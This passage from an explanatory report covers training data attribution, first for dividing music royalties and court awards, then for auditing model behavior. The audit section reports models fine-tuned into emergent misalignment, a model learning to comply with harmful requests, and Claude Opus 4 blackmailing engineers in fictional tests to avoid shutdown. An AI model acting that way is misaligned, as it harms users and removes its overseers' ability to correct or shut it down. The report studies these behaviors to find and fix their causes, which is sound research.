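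Some recordings seem to help with everything, so the common part of the scores is not simply an error. When Han and colleagues retrained without the 10% of recordings that scored highest on the common part, the models were less likely to produce the 480 pieces than models retrained without a random 10%. It may make sense to pay for this general help with a training fee and keep per-song payments for the specific part.

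### Attribution in music licenses

A license in Sweden already divides the money in a similar way. STIM, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, announced it in September 2025. Desmarais (2025) reported that the first licensee was Songfox, a startup whose users generate songs, and that the company Sureel would trace those songs to the human-made works behind them.

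STIM's licensees pay both for training and for the music their models generate. STIM divides the training money equally among all the works in the license. It intends to divide the money from generated music by attribution, but where attribution doesn't provide a reliable basis, it will use the works' role in the training data instead. Under STIM's *License for AI services*, the licensee must hire an approved attribution company to report which works influenced the generated music and to what extent. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and is initially requiring monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology.

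STIM has been more cautious about the license than the publicity suggests. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, from the international confederation of collecting societies, describes the revenues as auditable in real time. But according to Music Business Worldwide, STIM also said it was starting with "a deliberately limited repertoire" to stress-test the system. In May 2026, STIM's members voted for a separate category of AI rights, intended to give them more choice about AI licensing (STIM (2026)).

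Other companies have followed. In July 2026 the Canadian society SOCAN agreed to list the startup Musical AI as an approved attribution partner. SOCAN's chief executive, Jennifer Brown, said the agreement "establishes a foundation for attribution and compensation" (ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music*, 2026). The headline of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) suggests that payment will come later. The same month, Sureel and the distributor Symphonic announced that independent artists could opt in to revenue from AI-generated music that uses their work (WebWire's *Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution Unlock “Fair AI” Licensing Revenue*). In November Symphonic also licensed music to the AI company Sonilo for training, but questions about royalties remain, according to Hypebot's *AI Companies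 Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026).

Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse among the companies that promise to trace individual outputs to training data, while LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide split money by each owner's contribution to the dataset. The simpler split doesn't measure how much a recording influenced an output, but an owner can check it by counting what each owner contributed.

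Sureel's independence may become an issue. In June 2026 Warner Music Group, one of the three largest record companies, bought Sureel. ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) reports that Sureel will remain an independent platform. Even so, Warner will own a company that helps decide how much Warner's competitors get for their music. Other music owners would be wise to ask for the right to have someone else rerun the scores.

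These deals are good evidence that owners and AI companies are willing to use attribution, but no evidence that the scores are accurate, because the parties can sign a contract without first testing the method against retraining.

### Rankings and amounts

Tests such as the LDS check only the order of the scores, but payments also depend on their sizes. Suppose a platform has $1 million to divide among four catalogs, and two methods rank them identically:

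| Catalog | Score, method 1 | Payment | Score, method 2 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40 | $400,000 | 900 | $900,000 |
| X | 30 | $300,000 | 80 | $80,000 |
| Y | 20 | $200,000 | 15 | $15,000 |
| Z | 10 | $100,000 | 5 | $5,000 |

The two lists rank the catalogs in the same order, with a correlation of 1, but Z's owner gets 20 times as much under method 1. A test that compares only the order of the catalogs therefore can't show which method is right. If the platform paid by rank, as in Deng and colleagues' third rule, both methods would give the same payments: $480,000, $240,000, $160,000 and $120,000. But those payments would depend on arbitrary weights instead of the sizes of the scores.

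The difference between rankings and amounts matters more as attribution gets faster. Liu and colleagues trained a small model that can score a generated picture in milliseconds. It learned to reproduce the rankings from their own attribution method, so a platform could use it to find influential pictures but would have no basis for treating its scores as amounts.

In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both order and size on whole music catalogs. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a public sound generator, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They repeated the fine-tuning 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time, and measured how much the loss rose on 200 generated clips. The loss rose for 97.6% of the 4,400 artist-clip pairs, so nearly every catalog helped with nearly every clip.

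Zhang and colleagues compared these changes with scores from EK-FAC and from D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models. The two methods did about equally poorly on the usual test, with average rank correlations of 0.050 and 0.054 with the measured effects, but their scores differed greatly in size. For each artist, they calculated how much the score changed for each unit of change in the true effect. The median was 7,966 for EK-FAC, about 1,500 times as large as the 5.25 for D-TRAK.

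The scale also varied from artist to artist, so errors in it would not cancel out when a platform converts scores into shares, as a constant error would. The scale was negative for six artists under EK-FAC and three under D-TRAK, meaning that each of these artists tended to score higher on clips to which they had contributed less. One of the six was a classical musician with 31 tracks, whose catalog was the most consistent in genre.

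Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained only one model without each artist, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the weak correlation. They also fine-tuned an existing model on very little music, and they measured loss, not what listeners heard. But a second test, on a model that writes notes, gave similarly weak correlations for 100 artists. It used LoGra and TRAK on the same kind of model and the same song collection for which Deng and colleagues reported correlations of 0.37 and 0.41. Deng and colleagues had ranked random subsets of the songs, while Zhang and colleagues ranked individual artists, which is closer to what a royalty requires.

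### When a fixed fee is better than a royalty

Zhang and colleagues also ask what kind of contract makes sense when the scores are this noisy. In their model, a platform pays each creator a fixed fee plus a royalty, which is a percentage of the revenue that the scores attribute to that creator. Creators dislike income that fluctuates, and a number α represents how much. The model also needs a measure of how informative the scores are:

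I = Cov(score, true contribution) / Var(score).

Under ordinary measurement error, I is 0 if the scores reveal nothing about the true contribution and 1 if they predict it perfectly. The recommended royalty rate is

ρ = I / α,

limited to between 0 and 100%. If I is 0.5 and α is 2, the creator gets 25% of the attributed revenue, and the fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment. For the median artist in the experiment, I was only about 0.05 after correcting for scale, which gives a royalty of about 2.4%.

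Zhang and colleagues set a threshold above which a royalty serves the parties better than a fixed fee. With α at 2, which they treat as typical, none of the 22 artists reached it under either method. With α at 1 or below, one artist reached it under D-TRAK. That artist's catalog has 31 classical tracks and is apparently the same one whose EK-FAC scores were backward. The researchers estimate that today's methods achieve only about 10% of the benefit of perfect attribution over having no scores. Reaching half would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times as high.

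The conclusion depends partly on how they set up the problem. They prove that in their model, a platform interested only in profit would never offer a royalty, because it would have to raise the fixed fee to compensate creators for the risk. The model produces royalties only when they add a second goal, that payments should track contributions. Their main model also covers a single decision, so it leaves out a common reason for royalties, given by Deng and colleagues, that creators' income then grows with the platform's. But owners can share in that growth without attribution scores by taking a fixed percentage of revenue and dividing it equally, as STIM does with its training money.

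### Agreed formulas and court awards

The parties to a license can accept a formula they know is inaccurate. An owner may prefer an uncertain payment now to a lawsuit, and can ask for a higher fixed fee to cover the risk. The contract can include a trial period, an audit and a fallback, as STIM's does. An owner who thinks the scores are wrong can choose not to renew.

A defendant in court has not agreed to use any attribution method, so if the publisher wants a lost license fee, its expert has to show under Rule 702 that the method is reliable for that publisher's works. Other companies' use of the method is weak evidence of its error rate, and opposing counsel could quote STIM's own description of the technology. The developer has the same problem when it offers attribution scores to reduce an award of profits. *Sheldon* required only a reasonable approximation, but a method that gets the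 direction wrong for six of 22 artists may not provide one.

Licenses that use attribution can still help in court as evidence of price. If AI companies pay a percentage of revenue for a large music catalog, an expert can use that percentage to estimate what the defendant would have paid for a similar catalog, even if the scores that divide the money among songwriters are inaccurate. The expert should not say that the licensees accepted the scores as correct unless the contracts support it, because the court in *EcoFactor* rejected a very similar inference about a royalty rate. A developer that already pays some owners by attribution would also find it awkward to call the method worthless when another owner relies on it, though it could reply that it agreed to the formula for convenience.

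Dividing a class settlement falls somewhere between a contract and an award. Once the developer has agreed to pay a fixed total, it has little reason to care how the owners split it. But a judge still has to approve the division, and most class members had no part in negotiating it. An author who received $40 because of a noisy score would have a stronger objection than one who received the same flat payment as everyone else, as in *Bartz*.

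## Using attribution to audit model behavior

When a chatbot starts giving dangerous advice, its developer needs to know which training data caused the behavior and whether removing that data would stop it. Attribution scores can help with this kind of audit even when they are too inaccurate to divide money among authors, because the auditor uses them only to choose what to remove. She then retrains the model without that data and measures the behavior directly.

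An audit usually needs only the order of the scores. If every score is 1,500 times too large, the same documents are still at the top of the list. Mistakes also do less harm, because the developer loses only a little useful data when a document is wrongly flagged, while a mistake in apportionment sends one owner's royalty to another. Redundancy is less of a problem too. If 50 documents cause the same bad behavior, the auditor can remove all of them, provided the method ranks them all highly.

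Most audits so far concern fine-tuning, which takes a small fraction of the computation of the main training run. An auditor can therefore do the retraining that is usually too expensive for an expert in a copyright case.

### An audit step by step

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data, such as buggy code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) audited this effect in OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on 5,900 examples of bad advice. Their main results are for career advice.

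An auditor first has to define the behavior in a way she can measure. Paulo and colleagues asked the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and collected ten answers to each. A second language model graded the answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted any answer graded below 3 as misaligned. Fewer than 5% of the answers were misaligned before fine-tuning, compared with about 45% afterward.

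The researchers next scored every training example using EK-FAC, weighting each sample answer by how far its grade was from the average for the same question. The scores therefore reflect what separates bad answers from good ones, rather than what they share, such as being in English. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sample answers with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait.

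The auditor then reads the top-ranked examples for clues to why they matter. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the bad advice on several qualities. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate, and selecting data by these ratings changed the model's behavior less than selecting it by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

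Finally, the auditor removes the top-ranked examples or gives them less weight, retrains the model and measures the behavior again. For comparison, she also retrains it with the same amount of data removed at random, because training on less data can itself change a model. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each test to average out random variation. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% with the highest scores lowered it from 45% to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

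The auditor should also leave some test questions out of the scoring, or she may find only the data that affects the questions she used. When Paulo and colleagues computed the scores from half of the questions and tested the models on all of them, the results were much the same.

The experiment shows that the ranking is informative, but filtering with it did not fix the model, which still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time because all the examples were bad advice and 80% of them remained. A developer who knew this would discard the whole dataset. When the researchers mixed bad advice with good, WildGuard, an ordinary classifier of harmful text, told the two apart almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate as much as filtering with EK-FAC. Attribution is more useful when the harmful examples don't look harmful, or when they differ in how much damage they do.

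Quirke and colleagues report a similar result from Jaburi and colleagues, who traced emergent misalignment to fine-tuning data in 2025. Filtering the data by the attribution scores reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering it with WildGuard, and sometimes more.

An auditor should compute attribution scores with the model she is auditing rather than with another model. Paulo and colleagues compared scores from models of different families and sizes. For bad advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores worked to some extent, but usually less well than using OLMo's own.

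### Removing words instead of documents

Some audits work better when the auditor removes individual tokens. In the biosecurity test by Quirke and colleagues, removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss by 0.062, which reduces the typical probability of a correct answer by about 6%. Removing random tokens raised the loss by 0.003, a reduction of about 0.3%. The top-ranked tokens therefore mattered about 20 times as much as average ones, but the model kept most of its ability to answer correctly without them.

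The test was unusually clean because the researchers started with a model whose developers had heavily filtered biosecurity material out of its earlier training data. Much of the model's biosecurity knowledge therefore had to come from the fine-tuning data the researchers scored.

In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) got a much larger effect on emergent misalignment. They started with publicly released models that earlier fine-tuning had made misaligned. Using 6,849 examples of medical advice, they scored each token in the answers by how much that fine-tuning had raised its probability. The top 5% of tokens had 32% of the total score. When they fine-tuned new models but left the high-scoring tokens out of the loss, misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model. Leaving out an equal number of random tokens changed nothing. In Llama, the high-scoring tokens tended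 to express unwarranted certainty and were less likely than others to be medical terms. The same wrong advice in a more hesitant tone might therefore have caused less misalignment.

Removing whole documents can fail even when the scores contain useful information. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

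The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and with odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the scores for non-toxic answers and looking for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens. They then penalized those tokens, about 2% of the total, while training models from scratch. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. This is one of the few successful audits of pretraining, the main training run, although the models were small.

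### Audits of behavior that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the bad data themselves, so they knew there was something to find. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines a harmful behavior that arose by accident. OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It learned this during preference training, which teaches a model to favor the accepted answer over the rejected one in each pair of answers to the same prompt.

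The researchers recorded how the model's internal activity differed between complying with 150 such requests and refusing them. They ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched this pattern. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63% on 120 prompts from real conversations. Performance on tests of mathematics, instruction following and excessive refusal didn't decline.

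Two other changes worked better. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly lowered performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the training answers, and removing the data from the worst four reduced harmful answers by 84%.

Goodfire's ranking measures similarity, which doesn't by itself show what a retrained model would do. The evidence of causation comes from the retraining and a comparison with random removal. When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, a gradient-based influence method achieved a smaller reduction than Goodfire's, and scoring the data with it cost about $320, compared with $30 for Goodfire's. The gradient-based method did better only when they removed the smallest number of pairs.

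An audit can also find training examples that work against the developer's purpose. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) examined 200 examples meant to teach a 3-billion-parameter model when to refuse. When they retrained the model without examples that mainly affected something unintended, accuracy improved by up to 4.5 percentage points.

Developers of commercial models have also published audits, but these use methods other than attribution. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with ones that didn't. The reward for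 sounding nerdy scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

The habit had also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5. It thinks rewarded answers from earlier models helped spread the habit when those answers became training data for later models. An attribution method run on the fine-tuning data alone might have found the examples with goblins but missed the reward that produced them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. The company doesn't report a controlled comparison separating the effects of the reward and the data.

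Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English prompt in Russian. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This clue led the researchers to training data with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* examines which stage of training caused a behavior, rather than which documents did. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. Anthropic suspected that either later training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or the behavior came from pretraining and later training had failed to remove it. It ran a smaller version of the later training on a smaller model, and misaligned behavior fell only slightly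 before leveling off. Anthropic concluded that pretraining was largely responsible.

Adding documents about how Claude should behave and stories about well-behaved AI to the training data reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. This result is useful to a developer, but it doesn't identify any text that taught the model to blackmail people.

### What a removal test can't establish

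A successful removal test is evidence about the removed data as a group. Goodfire's results don't show that any one of the 30,000 pairs caused a harmful answer, and some of those pairs may have had no effect or even helped. The same applies to the four models whose data Goodfire removed together. To blame one supplier of training data, an auditor would have to remove that supplier's data alone.

Top-ranked examples may also share only general features with the behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues found that influential sentences were relevant on average but often lacked the specific feature they were testing. An auditor who notices a theme in 20 top-ranked documents therefore has a hypothesis, and needs to test it by removing other documents with the same theme.

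*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced emergent misalignment to web documents with a plausible theme, villains and domination. The documents came from a dataset that stood in for the models' real pretraining data. Fine-tuning on them didn't make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The documents may still have mattered during pretraining, because adding text to a finished model doesn't show what would happen if it were removed before training. Nobody has yet tested that removal with these documents.

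Some behaviors may not come from any small set of documents. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, points out that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up unwanted traits even after researchers remove the answers that obviously display them. If thousands of answers each contribute a tiny amount, removing the 10% with the highest attribution scores may reduce the trait no more than removing a random 10%.

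### Judging attribution by pretraining decisions

Matlin and colleagues argued in November 2026 that developers should judge attribution by whether it helps them choose pretraining data. A list of influential documents describes one training run and is little use for the next. A property that explains why those documents mattered, such as an overconfident tone, could become a filter for new data. Matlin and colleagues propose testing such filters on data not used to find them, and comparing them with simpler ways of choosing data using the same total compute, including the compute needed for the attribution scores.

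Evidence that data contributed to a model doesn't show that more of it would help, because the model may already have learned what it can from that kind of data. And if a change to the data does help, that doesn't prove that the developer's explanation for the improvement was right.

This is a good standard for developers, though a hard one to meet. Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments and accept that their position fails if filters based on attribution can't beat filters that need less compute. Goodfire's ranking, which needs less compute, beat a gradient-based method on one fine-tuning task, and a word search was enough to find goblins. The toxicity experiment is more encouraging, but Matlin and colleagues note that nobody has compared its filter with a low-compute classifier while counting the compute EK-FAC uses.

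Matlin and colleagues' standard would be wrong for apportionment, because a court deciding what a developer owes for 400 novels asks what the novels contributed to the model that earned the money. A novel may have contributed to that model even if training the next one on it would add nothing. Matlin and colleagues also say that showing a contribution never gives a developer permission to train on contested data.

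### Legal duties that could rest on an audit

Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out their audits as research or to fix their own models. It is unclear whether any regulator or court has yet relied on an attribution audit, but several legal duties could make one useful.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to examine their training data for biases that could harm people's safety or rights, and to take measures against them. The Act doesn't require attribution, but if a hiring model marks women down, a provider could use attribution to find the training examples that contribute to this, then use a removal test to show that deleting them reduced the bias. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and a similar audit could help.

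Outsiders can do much less. The EU and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but an auditor can't compute attribution scores from a summary or use one to retrain a model. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) criticizes the summaries for leaving out the practices and reasoning behind the datasets. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the California law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to block enforcement of the law against it while its challenge continues, and the court had not published a decision ten days later. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) lists outside audits among the possible uses of attribution but considers it highly unlikely that governments would require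 public access to it.

In a negligence claim, an injured user would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Suppose a chatbot's dangerous answer hurts someone, and the developer had carelessly trained it on bad advice. If retraining without that advice lowers the rate of dangerous answers from 45% to 40%, the advice accounts for only about one in nine dangerous answers, assuming that removing it makes no safe answer dangerous, so it probably didn't cause this one. If retraining lowers the rate by 63%, as in Goodfire's test, the advice probably caused the answer. Some US courts use similar reasoning for toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease.

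Such a figure is an average over the auditor's test prompts, which may differ from the injured user's conversation. A better test would run that conversation many times on the original model and on several retrained ones.

In design defect claims, many US states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. A retrained model is an alternative design that a jury can compare with the original. Goodfire's filtered model gave fewer harmful answers and did as well on the other tests, which is evidence a plaintiff would want. Swapping the answers made the model even safer but slightly worse at mathematics, so the two sides could argue about whether the trade-off was reasonable. US law hasn't settled when a chatbot counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after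 December 9, 2026.

Audits also create a risk for developers, because a company that finds the data behind a dangerous behavior and releases the model anyway has produced evidence against itself. This risk may discourage companies from auditing. US evidence law generally prevents plaintiffs from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, but it offers less protection to a developer that knew about the problem before the injury.

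An audit should be easier to defend under Rule 702 than an apportionment. The expert doesn't have to prove that her attribution method is accurate, because she used it only to decide which training data to remove. She can report how often each model gave dangerous answers and how much the results varied between training runs. Opposing counsel can still question her choice of prompts, or whether results from a small retrained model apply to the commercial one. But if the retrained models give fewer dangerous answers than models trained after removing the same amount of randomly chosen data, that result is valid even if the attribution scores were poor estimates of influence.
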